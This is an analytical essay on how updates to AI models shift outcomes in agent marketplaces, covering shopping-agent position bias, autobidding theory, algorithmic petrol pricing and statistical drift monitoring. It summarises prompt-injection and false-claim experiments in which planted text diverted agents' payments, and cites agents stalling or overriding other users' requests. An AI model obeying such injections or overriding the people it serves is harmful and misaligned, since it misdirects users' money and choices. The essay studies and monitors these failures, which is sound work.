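Participants who told their agents to bargain aggressively sold items for about $6 more. Almost all of that difference came from their higher asking prices, and after adjusting for those prices, Anthropic found no clear benefit to sellers or buyers. But participants chose their own bargaining style, so this comparison is weaker than the one between randomly assigned models. Anthropic also cites Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies did affect how well their agents performed.

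In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and told Claude in a five-minute chat what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched books and struck deals on an open trading floor. Anthropic re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

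In the auction experiments, by contrast, rewording the prompt could greatly improve or ruin an agent's bids. The difference may be that describing how an auction works supplies a step the agent had missed, while telling it to be tough gives it no new skill. If so, a deployer whose agent bargains worse after an update may not be able to fix the problem by editing the prompt.

Agents in Project Swap traded well, and the market fell short mostly because they knew too little about the people they represented. Each participant ranked ten books, and the agents ordered 61% of the pairs of books the same way, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. With so little information, a better negotiator may just be more effective at getting a book its owner doesn't want. In Project Deal, one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. A longer interview might help the participants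 as a group more than a stronger model would.

### The same shelf, different purchases

Even if a shopping agent doesn't bargain, its model still determines which sellers it buys from. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop called ACES that shows an agent eight products in two rows of four. The agent gets a picture of the page and a request to choose something suitable for a typical person.

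Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch, the Fitbit Inspire, 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. If every agent moved from Sonnet 4 to GPT-4.1, the seller would lose over 40% of its sales to agents, even though neither the watch nor buyers' preferences had changed. The seller would have to cut its price by about 43% to recover those sales, given GPT-4.1's estimated price sensitivity. Such shifts should be smaller when owners tell their agents what they want, because that leaves fewer choices to the model.

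To find out what drives the choices, Allouah and colleagues shuffled the products' positions, attached labels at random and varied prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. For each of eight product categories they created 500 such pages. From the purchases they estimated a score Uⱼ for each product, where the chance of buying product j is

exp(Uⱼ) / Σ exp(Uₖ),

with the sum running over all eight products. Their estimates imply the following chances of purchase if all eight products are identical.

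| Position on the page | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, first | 11% | 37% | 13% |
| Top row, second | 27% | 12% | 8% |
| Top row, third | 23% | 12% | 20% |
| Top row, fourth | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| Whole bottom row | 23% | 26% | 41% |

Labels also affected each model differently. For a product with a 10% chance of being bought, an "Overall Pick" label from the platform raised the chance to 20% with GPT-4.1, 24% with Sonnet 4 and 43% with Gemini. A "Sponsored" label lowered it to between 8% and 9%.

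The October 2025 version of the paper adds a comparison between the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash and its official release. Purchases shifted substantially from some products to others, and the model went from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top row. A seller that had paid for a good position could have lost its advantage even though both versions were called Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Newer models make fewer obvious mistakes. When one of several otherwise identical products was 1% cheaper, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose it more than 63% of the time and GPT-4o about 25%, and later models generally did better. But when products differ in several respects, no single choice is right, so improved models may still choose differently.

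Telling the agents to ignore position barely reduced their position bias. Replacing the web page with a plain text list didn't remove the bias either, though the position Sonnet 4 favoured moved from the middle of the top row to the top of the list. A change in how the shop presents its products can therefore redistribute sales much as a new model can.

### Selling and assigning positions

Platforms often charge sellers for prominent positions. Suppose 1,000 agents visit a page of identical products and a seller earns $10 per sale. Moving the seller's product from the bottom right corner to the top left is worth about $3,300 if the agents run on GPT-4.1, but only about $700 if they run on Sonnet 4. A seller that had agreed to pay $2,000 for the move would lose money if the agents switched from GPT-4.1 to Sonnet 4.

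The platform's rule would also be wrong if it auctioned the first place as the best one, because the highest bidder would get the worst place in the top row for Sonnet 4. Charging sellers per sale would tie their payments to the agents' purchases but would not change the order of positions. If half the agents ran on each model, the first place would still be the best, but only slightly, at 24% against 20% for the second.

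Shuffling the products separately for each agent gives identical products an equal 12.5% chance of being chosen, whatever the model's position bias, and the platform doesn't need to know that bias. But the platform gives up the income from selling positions and can't put the most suitable products first. Shuffling also doesn't correct a model's preference for particular brands or labels.

If the previous model favoured products in the first column, their sales records partly reflect that position. A platform that keeps ranking products by past sales after an update therefore preserves the old model's bias, even if the new model doesn't share it.

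### Fast replies, long lists and false claims

Agents can also be sensitive to the order in which offers arrive. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated purchases from search to payment in an open-source environment built at Microsoft. Customers' agents search a directory, question businesses and pay for the offer they choose, while businesses' agents answer questions and make offers. The largest markets had 100 customers and 300 restaurants or contractors, all fictional.

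A customer's gain is V × F − P. V is the value of a correct order, set at twice the average price of the items. F is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise, so a nearly correct order is worth nothing. P is the price.

When the agents received the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible total gain. They did worse when they had to search for themselves. Lengthening the list of results from 3 to 100 reduced customers' total gains by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 at minimal reasoning and 65% with Sonnet 4. A platform that had tested long lists on GPT-4o would have found them nearly harmless, but its customers could then have lost most of their gains when they moved to Sonnet 4.

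Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received. Agents accepted it between 60% and 100% of the time, and in most cases they almost never accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times, though it was 4.5 times in the mildest case, when GPT-4.1 hired contractors. A business could therefore lose customers if an update made its agent think longer, even if its offers improved. Anthropic warned in August 2026 that harmless quirks of individual agents might compound into unwanted outcomes for a whole system, and a race to reply first would be an example.

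A talk on Microsoft Research's *Magentic Marketplace* calls for training agents in social reasoning. That might reduce their bias toward early offers, but the improvement would have to survive the next model update. The platform could instead hold all offers until a deadline and deliver them together in random order, so that sending an offer faster would bring no advantage, whichever model the agents run on.

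The Magentic Marketplace results on list order seem to conflict with those from ACES. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each of three identical businesses in a search list about equally often, although both had strong position preferences in the ACES shop. One possible reason is that an agent in Magentic Marketplace has to contact businesses before it can buy. If it contacts all three and takes the first reply, their order in the list no longer matters. An agent that passes a test for position bias in one purchasing procedure may therefore fail in another.

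Bansal and colleagues also planted manipulative text in businesses' descriptions: invented awards or customer reviews, false scare stories about rivals, or prompt injections, which are written to look like instructions to the agent. Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, though the stronger injection had some success with Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two small open models were much more vulnerable, and injections often diverted all of these models' payments to the dishonest business.

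A deployer that replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 would thus have gained considerable protection against deception, and one that switched to a small open model to save money would have lost it. But the models that were hardest to deceive were not necessarily the best at comparing offers or handling long lists. Sonnet 4.5 was the hardest to deceive, yet under some conditions it accepted the first offer every time. GPT-4o was easier to deceive but handled long lists best.

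### When both sides adapt

These experiments are most informative about the first days after an update, when some agents' behaviour has changed but nobody has responded yet. Bansal and colleagues describe their markets as static because neither the agents nor the market learned from earlier trades. They suggest using the same environment to study repeated trading and unexpected shocks.

Users with weaker agents can respond by upgrading too. Suppose Opus costs $1 more per deal to run than Haiku. In the price table from Project Deal, a buyer or seller who switches alone gains more than $2, so both switch. The price then ends up within $0.23 of where it started, and neither side recovers the extra $1 it pays unless the better agents also find trades that the weaker ones would have missed. But users must realise they are losing before they respond this way. If they are as unaware as the participants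 in Project Deal, the weaker agents may stay in use and the transfers may continue.

Sellers can also adjust to the new buyers. In another ACES experiment, Allouah and colleagues let an AI agent rewrite one product's description after seeing what the buying agents had chosen. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buyers' model. In three quarters of cases there was no detectable change, but the largest gain was 23.6 points. Only one seller could adapt. If all eight did, their average gain would be zero, since shares add up to 100%. After a further update, each of them might have to start again.

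Dishonest sellers will adapt too, so the manipulation results probably overstate how safe an agent is. The false claims in Magentic Marketplace came from a fixed set of strategies. A real seller could try hundreds of wordings against a new model and keep the one that worked. Every agent running on that model would then be exposed to it.

The models in Project Deal, ACES and Magentic Marketplace all date from 2025 or earlier, so their individual scores are out of date. But large differences between models persist. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested frontier models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four simulated settings where users' agents had to share something, such as a budget or a group food order. In every setting, the group did worse with one agent per user than with a single agent serving everyone. The agents' faults, which included stalling and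 overriding other users' requests, varied considerably by model and setting.

The remedies also varied by setting. Agents sharing a budget did better with a designated leader and clear priorities. For group orders, blocking an agent from ordering until it had read its messages fixed more failed orders than running them again. Like a deadline for offers, that block doesn't depend on the agent behaving well, so it is more likely to work with the next version than an instruction to read messages first.

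## Deployed markets: what happened when software replaced human bidders and price setters

Online advertising offers a much longer record than the simulated marketplaces, because its bidders changed while the auctions kept running. When somebody searches the web or opens a page, an auction decides within milliseconds which ad appears. Advertisers used to set a bid for each group of keywords. Many now give a program called an autobidder a goal and a limit, such as getting as many sales as possible at an average cost of no more than $20 per sale. The autobidder predicts how likely each viewer is to buy and bids accordingly.

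Autobidders are much simpler than language models, and advertisers chose to use them. But autobidders changed bidders' goals without any change in the auction rules, and a model update can do the same.

### Why truthful bidding stopped being best

Standard auction theory assumes that a bidder maximises profit, which is value minus payment. An autobidder with a return-on-spend limit maximises value alone, while keeping total value at or above some multiple of total spending. If that multiple is 1, the advertiser only has to break even overall.

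Two ad spaces are for sale in separate second-price auctions, and each is worth $10 to an advertiser. The highest rival bid is $4 for the first and $14 for the second.

| Bid on each space | Spaces won | Value | Spending | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 (truthful) | First | $10 | $4 | $6 |
| $15 | Both | $20 | $18 | $2 |

A profit maximiser should bid truthfully. An autobidder should bid $15, because this doubles the value it wins and keeps its spending within the limit. The $6 it saves on the first space more than covers the $4 it overpays for the second. If the rival's $14 was its true value, the second space went to the bidder who valued it less, and efficiency is 20/24, or 83%. The seller's revenue rises from $14 to $18, so it has little reason to object.

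The auction's strategy-proofness is still useful to an autobidder. Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta (2019), in *Autobidding with Constraints*, derived the best bid for such a program. In the simple case here, it is

b = (1 + 1/γ)v,

where v is the value of the space and γ is the extra value the program could obtain if it were allowed to overspend by $1. The program therefore bids the same multiple of its value everywhere and doesn't have to study its rivals auction by auction. They proved that this kind of formula is optimal only if the auction is truthful for profit maximisers.

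*Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (2023) shows that an advertiser can gain by misreporting its limit to its own autobidder in both first-price and second-price auctions. A marketplace of language-model agents could have the same problem if owners exaggerate in their instructions to the agents.

### How much value the new objective can cost

Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta also proved that if every advertiser uses an optimal autobidder, the total value in equilibrium is at least half the maximum. They measure value as the most each advertiser would be willing and able to pay for what it won.

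*Auction Design in an Auto-bidding Setting* (Mehta, 2022) outlines the reasoning. When a space goes to the wrong bidder, the winner pays at least the bid of the advertiser that values it most. That bid is at least the advertiser's value, because an autobidder gains nothing by bidding less. Together, the misallocated spaces are therefore worth no more to the advertisers that value them most than the winners spent, and the limit keeps total spending below the total value received. So the maximum total value can't be more than twice the value achieved.

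Losses that large are possible. Suppose advertiser A values one space at $100 and nobody else wants it. A values a second space at $1, and B values it at $99. Because A gets the first space for free, it can bid $100 for the second and pay $99 for something worth $1 to it. B can't outbid A without breaking its own limit. The total value is $101, but it would be $199 if B got the second space.

Later work looked for auctions that do better. The table converts the main results into guaranteed shares of the maximum value.

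| Auction | Bidders | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Truthful profit maximisers | 100% |
| Second-price | Autobidders | 50% |
| First-price | Autobidders that use one multiple everywhere | 100% |
| First-price | Autobidders that can vary the multiple | 50% |
| First-price | Autobidders and profit maximisers | 46% |
| Randomised, truthful | Two autobidders | 53% |
| Randomised, first-price | Two autobidders | 56% |

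The two middle rows for first-price auctions with autobidders come from *Efficiency of non-truthful auctions under auto-bidding* (Liaw, Mehta and Perlroth, 2022). If an autobidder can vary its bid multiple between auctions, it bids low where competition is weak and uses the savings to overbid elsewhere. A software update that enabled autobidders to do this would help any one advertiser but halve the market's efficiency guarantee.

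The randomised auctions sometimes give the space to the lower bidder when the bids are close. In Mehta's version, the lower bidder wins 40% of the time unless the higher bid is at least 1.7 times as large. The improvement is small, and Liaw and his co-authors prove that it disappears as the number of bidders grows.

A platform can do better if it knows roughly what each space is worth to each advertiser. According to *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024), adding each advertiser's estimated value to its bid raises the second-price guarantee from 50% to 67% if the estimates are exact. Advertising platforms often have such estimates because they predict clicks and sales themselves, but a marketplace whose participants bring their own AI agents usually won't have them.

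Autobidders may also never reach an equilibrium. A common method is to raise the multiple while there is room under the limit and lower it when there isn't. *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (2024) shows that two bidders using this method can settle on different multiples depending on where they started, and three can cycle forever. The 2024 survey cites proofs that a guarantee of half the maximum holds even without convergence if all the autobidders use certain learning methods. Giannis Fikioris and Éva Tardos allowed budget-limited bidders to use different methods. If each does as well as it could have with the best fixed multiple, the guarantee is 41% of the maximum.

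Jiang and Skoulakis (2026) find in *Revenue Guarantee of Anonymous Pricing for Mixed Bidders* that when some bidders maximise value, a first-price auction with a reserve can earn less than offering the item at the reserve price, so competition can reduce revenue. The earlier advice to recruit another bidder instead of estimating a distribution assumed that bidders maximise profit. It could become bad advice if an update makes agents chase volume.

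### How long bidders took to adjust to a new rule

Advertising exchanges later changed the rules too. AppNexus, Index Exchange and OpenX began moving from second-price to first-price auctions in 2017, and Google Ad Manager completed its move at the end of 2019, according to *Optimal No-regret Learning in Repeated First-price Auctions* (2020). One reason was that advertisers suspected some exchanges of setting price floors just below the highest bid, even after seeing the bids. In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, so it doesn't need to trust anyone's report of the other bids.

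Another reason was that publishers had begun comparing offers from several exchanges. If one exchange receives bids of 6 and 5, its second-price auction offers the publisher 5. If another receives bids of 10 and 1, it offers 1. The publisher takes the 5, although a bidder on the other exchange was willing to pay 10.

*Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions* (Goke, Weintraub and colleagues, 2021) studies a case where the auction rule changed and the bidders stayed, which is the reverse of a model update. The case shows how long experienced, largely automated bidders take to find a new strategy. Publishers on AppNexus, later renamed Xandr, switched auction formats at different times, so the paper compares prices at publishers that had switched with prices at publishers that hadn't.

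In theory, bidders should start bidding below their values as soon as the format changes. With two bidders whose values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, the average price is 33 in both formats if they bid optimally. If they keep bidding truthfully after the switch, the average price doubles to 67. The table gives the price jumps measured by two methods. The second, a synthetic comparison, weights the publishers that did not switch so that their earlier prices match those of the publishers that did.

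| Switch | Publishers | Jump, simple comparison | Jump, synthetic comparison | Time until the rise faded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 160 | 73% | 43% | Not within about two months |
| September 2019 | 44 | 34% | 25% | About 60 days or 10 weeks |
| April 2020 | 15 | 41% | 25% | About 30 days or 15 weeks |
| June 2020 | 1 | 63% | Not significant | About 30 days, by the first method |

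The most likely explanation is that many bidders at first bid too close to their values and then learned to bid less. This took weeks or months, even though publishers had announced the change and every bid request included the auction type. The timing is uncertain, since the two methods give different results for the April 2020 switch and some prices rose again later. Separate evidence cited by Goke and his co-authors also suggests that bidders learned slowly. Alcobendas and Zeithammer studied one publisher's individual bids and found that bids for about half of the ads were still too high after three months.

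Some bidders adjusted faster than others. In three of the four switches, prices rose less for advertisers using the exchange's own bidding algorithm than for other advertisers. A market can therefore contain several strategies for months after a change that affects everyone on the same day.

A seller that judged the new format by its first month would have overestimated the benefit. It could also have been misled by looking only at the average price. At the publishers that switched in September 2019, the average price rose by 21% from one month to the next, but the number of ads sold fell by 43% and revenue fell by 31%.

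### Pricing software at German petrol stations

Automation changed the buyers in advertising and the sellers at petrol stations. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) stud
ied the effect on competition between petrol stations in Germany. German stations must report every price change to a public authority, so researchers have an unusually complete price record. Pricing software became widely available in 2017, but the record doesn't show which stations use it.

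Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu inferred from the prices which stations had adopted pricing software. Clark and Ershov (2023), in a summary with the same title, describe four signs of adoption: how many times a day a station changes its price, how quickly it responds to rivals, how strongly it responds to changes in the oil price, and how strongly it responds to changes in the local weather. For each sign, the researchers found the week with the sharpest break from the station's earlier behaviour. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017.

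Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins, such as having better managers. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. They reasoned that a head office may subsidise the software, and that its decision shouldn't depend on conditions at a single station.

Adopting pricing software raised margins by about 15% on average, and the increase came from stations with competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% if all of them adopted it and didn't rise if only some did. One station's adoption could therefore look harmless if some of its rivals hadn't adopted yet.

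In the 2021 draft, which put the margin increase for two-station markets at 38%, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. By then, stations had become more likely to match a rival's price cut at once, but no more likely to follow a price increase. If a rival always matches a cut, cutting wins few customers, so this pattern is consistent with software that gradually learned not to compete. The researchers know of no direct evidence that any station or software company broke the law.

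The researchers never observed a station installing the software, so the conclusion is less certain than the size of the effect suggests. A new manager or pricing policy could also produce two breaks in a month, and a station that installed the software without visibly changing its pricing would count as a non-adopter. The brand measure depends on the same inferences, so if a head office changed its pricing policy in 2017 for some other reason, the estimated effect of software could include the effect of that change. The estimates also changed between versions of the study. An earlier draft put the increase for two-station markets at 28%, and the average increase was 9% in both drafts before it became 15%. The finding that margins rise only when all the stations adopt is more stable than these estimates.

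The data also don't show which program each station used. Harrington (2024) reports that software from one company, a2i Systems, was widely adopted in Germany. Competing stations may therefore have run the same program, which could have helped them coordinate. Clark and Ershov suggest that a census of pricing software could help separate the effect of rivals sharing a program from the effect of rivals using different ones.

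The most important gap for studying updates is the lack of a version history. The year's delay could have occurred because the program was learning or because the supplier released an improved version in 2018, and the price record isn't enough to tell which.

Shared software can also benefit buyers. The 2021 draft cites research by Decarolis and Rovigatti, which found that when advertisers bid through a common intermediary, prices fell at the platform's expense.

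Evidence from other markets is less direct. Clark and Ershov count more than 20 lawsuits in 2022 and 2023 against RealPage, whose software helps landlords set rents, but these were allegations, not estimates of the software's effect. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) cites further work linking pricing algorithms to higher prices. In its own laboratory experiment, however, people often overrode the algorithm or undercut it, and prices fell over time. Most German adopters reportedly run their software without supervision, which removes that check on prices.

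### Shopping agents and what carries over to them

Shopping agents built on language models are already in use. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) cites Amazon's Alexa for Shopping and an Adobe report that online holiday sales reached a record $257.8 billion as consumers took up generative AI tools. That total covers all online shopping, so it doesn't measure how agents choose. According to the literature review in *When Agents Shop for You* (2026), the evidence that purchases depend on the model comes from experiments. The results it cites from live commerce concern sellers' assistants, which increased sales and reduced returns.

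As of December 2026, there seems to be no published field study that isolates the effect of a model update on a market. The advertising and petrol studies are the closest substitutes, but they involve different software.

The guarantee of half the maximum value may be the most useful result to carry over, because its proof doesn't need an equilibrium. It needs agents in a second-price auction to bid at least their values and to spend no more in total than the value they receive. Suppose an update weakens both conditions, so that agents bid at least a fraction s of their values and spend at most k times the value they receive. The same reasoning then guarantees a share of

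1/(1 + k/s).

If agents bid 30% below their values but respect the spending limit, the guarantee falls from 50% to 41%. If they also overspend by 10%, it falls to 39%. A platform that can measure sales can enforce the spending limit itself, whichever model an agent runs on, but it can't so easily stop an agent from bidding too little.

Guarantees that assume equilibrium carry over less well. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) studies auctions in which AI agents bid for the right to answer a user's prompt. An agent's value is the reward it expects for its answer minus the cost of producing it. For profit-maximising agents in equilibrium, the 63% guarantee for first-price auctions rises to 74% if, at least 90% of the time, four agents each have a value of at least 90% of the average best value. With 16 such agents, it rises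 to 84%.

In simulated auctions on a dataset of language models' answers, losses were smaller than in the worst case. But Trivedi and co-authors expect close competition partly because cheap models are often trained to imitate the best ones. Models that share an origin may also share faults, so one bad update could make several competitors worse at the same time. And if agents adapt as slowly as the advertising bidders did, the market may be out of equilibrium for weeks after each update.

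The advertising evidence also comes from favourable conditions. The bidders' objective changed once, advertisers chose the new one, and it was simple enough that researchers could write it down and derive a new guarantee from it. A model update can change an agent's objective without notice, and the agent's owner may not be able to say what the new objective is. Another update may also arrive before the market has adjusted to the last one. Google redirected one model's users to its successor after eight weeks, about as long as advertising bidders needed to adjust after the September 2019 switch.

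Frequent updates could occasionally help buyers. If the German software needed a year of uninterrupted learning before it stopped competing, replacing it every few months might have kept margins down. Updates are less likely to help with language models, which charged high prices in the pricing experiments without a long training period.

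## Monitoring: detecting a change in behaviour after deployment

Researchers had to use old price records to work out when German petrol stations began using pricing software. A marketplace operator can instead record how agents behave before an update, keep testing them, and raise an alarm when the results move away from that baseline. How soon the alarm comes depends mostly on what the operator measures and how many agents it can test together.

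### What to measure

An ordinary bid doesn't show what the item is worth to the agent's owner. In a planted test auction, the operator chooses that value. For example, it can open an account as an owner and tell its agent that the item is worth 90. If the agent then bids 63, the operator can tell that the bid is too low.

Market outcomes can stay the same when an agent's behaviour changes. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, the right agent won every time, even with the model that hardly ever bid its exact value, and the message checker accepted those bids. But outcomes can also reveal changes that planted auctions miss, so an operator needs to monitor both outcomes and planted auctions.

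| What the operator measures | A change it can show | A change it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Bids in planted auctions | Agents start bidding 10% below the values they were given | An agent misjudges what its real owner wants |
| Prices, sellers' market shares and failed trades | Sellers start matching each other's prices | Bids become untruthful, but the same agents win |
| Behaviour on fixed probe tasks | An agent stops cooperating in the last round of a standard game | A change that appears only with long histories or certain trading partners |

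### The CUSUM test

E. S. Page published the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, in 1954. It adds up the evidence that something has changed. Suppose agents bid truthfully in 95% of planted auctions, and the operator wants to detect a fall to 85%. The test has three steps.

1. Score each bid by the logarithm of how much likelier it is at the 85% rate than at the 95% rate. A truthful bid scores ln(0.85/0.95), or −0.11, and an untruthful one scores ln(0.15/0.05), or 1.10.
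2. Add the score to a running total, and reset the total to zero whenever it becomes negative.
3. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a threshold h.

If the first five bids are truthful, untruthful, truthful, truthful and untruthful, the totals after each bid are 0, 1.10, 0.99, 0.88 and 1.97. One untruthful bid raises the total by almost as much as ten truthful bids can lower it.

A threshold of h guarantees an average of at least eʰ observations before a false alarm. To allow one false alarm per 10,000 observations, the operator sets h to ln 10,000, which is about 9.2. While agents are truthful 95% of the time, each observation lowers the total by 0.05 on average, so it keeps returning to zero. After the fall to 85%, each observation adds an average of 0.85 × (−0.11) + 0.15 × 1.10, or about 0.07, so the total takes about 130 observations to reach 9.2.

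This threshold is cautious. In the example, it would raise a false alarm only about once every 300,000 observations. An operator that calculates the false-alarm rate exactly could lower the threshold to about 5.8 and detect the change in about 75 observations.

Gary Lorden (1971) and George Moustakides (1986) proved that CUSUM is optimal, according to *Many Steps into One* (2026), which uses the test to decide when an agent should stop reusing stored reasoning. But the test is optimal only for the change it was designed to detect. If it was designed for a fall in truthful bids to 85% and they fall only to 92%, the total still drifts towards zero, and the alarm may take thousands of observations. A test designed for a fall to 92% would need about 1,100.

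Prices are a much noisier signal than planted bids. Suppose two bidders in a second-price auction have values between 0 and 100, and both start bidding 10% below their values. The average price falls from 33 to 30, but single prices typically differ from the average by about 24. With the same threshold, a CUSUM test would need roughly 900 auctions to detect the change from prices, whereas nine untruthful bids in a row are enough in planted auctions.

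The baseline also has to come from the model under test. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed detection rules on GPT-4o Mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. A CUSUM rule detected 6 of 18 real drifts on Llama 3 70B and 1 of 18 on Gemma 3 12B. A simpler threshold rule detected more, but it raised false alarms in 6 of 12 conversations without drift on Llama and 3 of 12 on Gemma. An operator that accepts a new version therefore has to measure a new baseline for it.

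### Pooling agents that share a model

An update that changes many agents at once is easier to detect than one that changes a single agent. An agent that takes part in one planted auction a day needs more than four months to produce 130 observations. If 100 agents run on the same model, together they produce that many in less than two days, with one or two from each agent.

Pooling works only if the operator knows which agents share a model, which is the statistical reason for making agents disclose their model version. Suppose 20 of the 100 agents move to a new version and become truthful 85% of the time, while the other 80 stay at 95%. The average for all 100 falls only to 93%, and the pooled total keeps drifting back to zero. If the operator knows which 20 moved, it can pool those alone and detect the change in about a week.

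The calculation assumes that agents err independently, meaning that once the version is known, one agent's misreport doesn't make another's more likely. *Many Steps into One* points to evidence that language models' errors are correlated. If the correlation between any two agents is 0.1, a day's 100 bids contain about as much information as 9 independent ones, and detection takes two weeks instead of two days.

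Correlation also causes false alarms. If a badly worded item description leads 17 of the 100 agents to misreport on the same day, the total rises by more than 9.2 even though no model has changed. Operators can reduce this risk by giving agents different items and descriptions.

### Checking the results every day

An ordinary significance test with a 5% error rate is valid for a single check of the data. If an operator repeats it every day, each check adds another chance of a false alarm. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, ran such a test after every observation on data where nothing had changed, and it raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs.

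Tests based on e-values avoid this problem by treating monitoring as a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The operator starts with an imaginary stake of 1. In the planted auctions, it could multiply the stake by 3 (0.15/0.05) after an untruthful bid and by 0.895 (0.85/0.95) after a truthful one. These multipliers are the e-values. If agents are still truthful 95% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 0.895 = 1, so the bets make no money on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%. If the operator raises an alarm only when the stake reaches 20, it can check after every bid for as long as it likes and still have at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

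The logarithms of these multipliers are the CUSUM scores, but unlike the CUSUM total, the stake never resets. It shrinks while nothing is wrong. If behaviour changed after 1,000 normal bids, the stake would typically need more than 700 further bids to get back to 1. In *E-detectors*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) solve this by starting a new bet at every observation and combining the bets. Their method still guarantees a minimum average time between false alarms and doesn't require independent observations.

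An e-detector also doesn't require a full description of normal behaviour. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) notes that classical CUSUM thresholds usually require one, which is impractical for free text. CUSUM suits the share of truthful bids well because it is a single number, but an e-detector is better for negotiation messages.

Most updates change something, so an operator may want to ignore small differences. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) describes a method that gives the same prompts to an old and a new model, scores both responses, and uses a betting-based statistical test to check whether the scores differ by more than a chosen tolerance. An operator with access to both versions could run this test before letting the new one trade.

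### A new model or new demand

Lower bids in live auctions may mean that a model has changed or that owners want the items less. Li solves a similar problem for companies that use a language model to judge their product. When the scores fall, either the product or the judge may have changed, so Li's method has the judge keep re-scoring a fixed set of examples that people have labelled. A change in the product can't affect those scores, so if they move, the judge has changed.

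The method runs one test on the product's scores and another on the fixed examples. If the second test raises an alarm before the first, or within a set period after it, the method attributes the change to the judge; otherwise, it attributes the change to the product. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. With a stricter scoring prompt, it did so in 110 of 120 runs on the first dataset and in all 240 on the second, where the prompt shifted the scores more.

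Planted auctions can serve the same purpose in a market, because changes in demand don't alter the values the operator assigns. If live bids fall but planted bids stay the same, the cause is probably demand. The operator has to run planted auctions often enough to detect a new model before the set period ends, or it will attribute the fall to demand too early. Under Li's rule, a change is also attributed to the judge when both things have changed, so an operator using it could overlook a fall in demand that coincides with an update. An agent that reads recent market prices may also change its planted bids when demand changes.

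Another approach is to predict how bids should respond to new demand. *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning* (2020) tested this on 762 days of bidding when bids had shifted from their earlier pattern. Methods that extrapolated from past bids predicted the new bids less accurately than a method that assumed bidders were learning to earn more. If actual bids differ from the prediction, the agents may have changed. But the prediction is reliable only if the old agents learned in the assumed way.

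### Checking which model is answering

An operator or deployer can also test whether a service still runs the model it advertises. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares a service's responses with those of a trusted copy of the model. The test counts the positions at which two responses have the same character, and checks whether responses from the same source match more often than responses from different sources. Shuffling the responses between the two sources shows how large a difference can arise by chance. In summer 2024, 11 of 31 services offering Meta's Llama models failed the test.

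*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* needs much less text. It sends a single letter and tracks the probabilities the model assigns to possible first tokens (words or parts of words) of its answer. Many services don't reveal these probabilities, so *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* looks for prompts on which two first tokens are almost exactly tied. Even a tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, which makes one of the two answers disappear. In 23 days, this method found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints. The provider's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which a completely different model had replaced the original.

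Newer methods measure habits that are harder to disguise. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent several equivalent tools for a task, such as three calendars, and records how often it picks each. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) asks a model for random digits or strings, because each model departs from true randomness in its own way.

| Method | Detection | Cost | Main weakness |
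|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing whole responses | 77% of compressed or watermarked copies (median) | Less than $1 per audit | Weak against small changes in numerical precision |
| First-token probabilities | 91.5%* | $0.14 a year, checking hourly | Only 23% of endpoints reveal the probabilities |
| Tied first tokens | 90%* | $2.20 a year, checking hourly | No usable prompts at 22% of endpoints |
| Choice of tools | All 630 pairs of different models | 1,000 queries, less than $1 | Can miss a service that swaps the model for only some requests |
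| Random strings | 85% when another model answers 30% of requests | 80 queries | 54 of 272 pairs too similar to test reliably |

*The chance that the method rates a changed model as more different than an unchanged one. Guessing would score 50%.

The random-string method can also estimate the share of responses that come from a substitute model. Suppose 2% of the advertised model's answers look unusual, compared with 60% of the substitute's. If 19.4% of a service's answers look unusual, the substitute's share is (19.4 − 2)/(60 − 2), or 30%. In the tests, the estimates were typically within 4 percentage points of the true share. A marketplace could estimate its population mix this way if its agents agreed to answer the probes.

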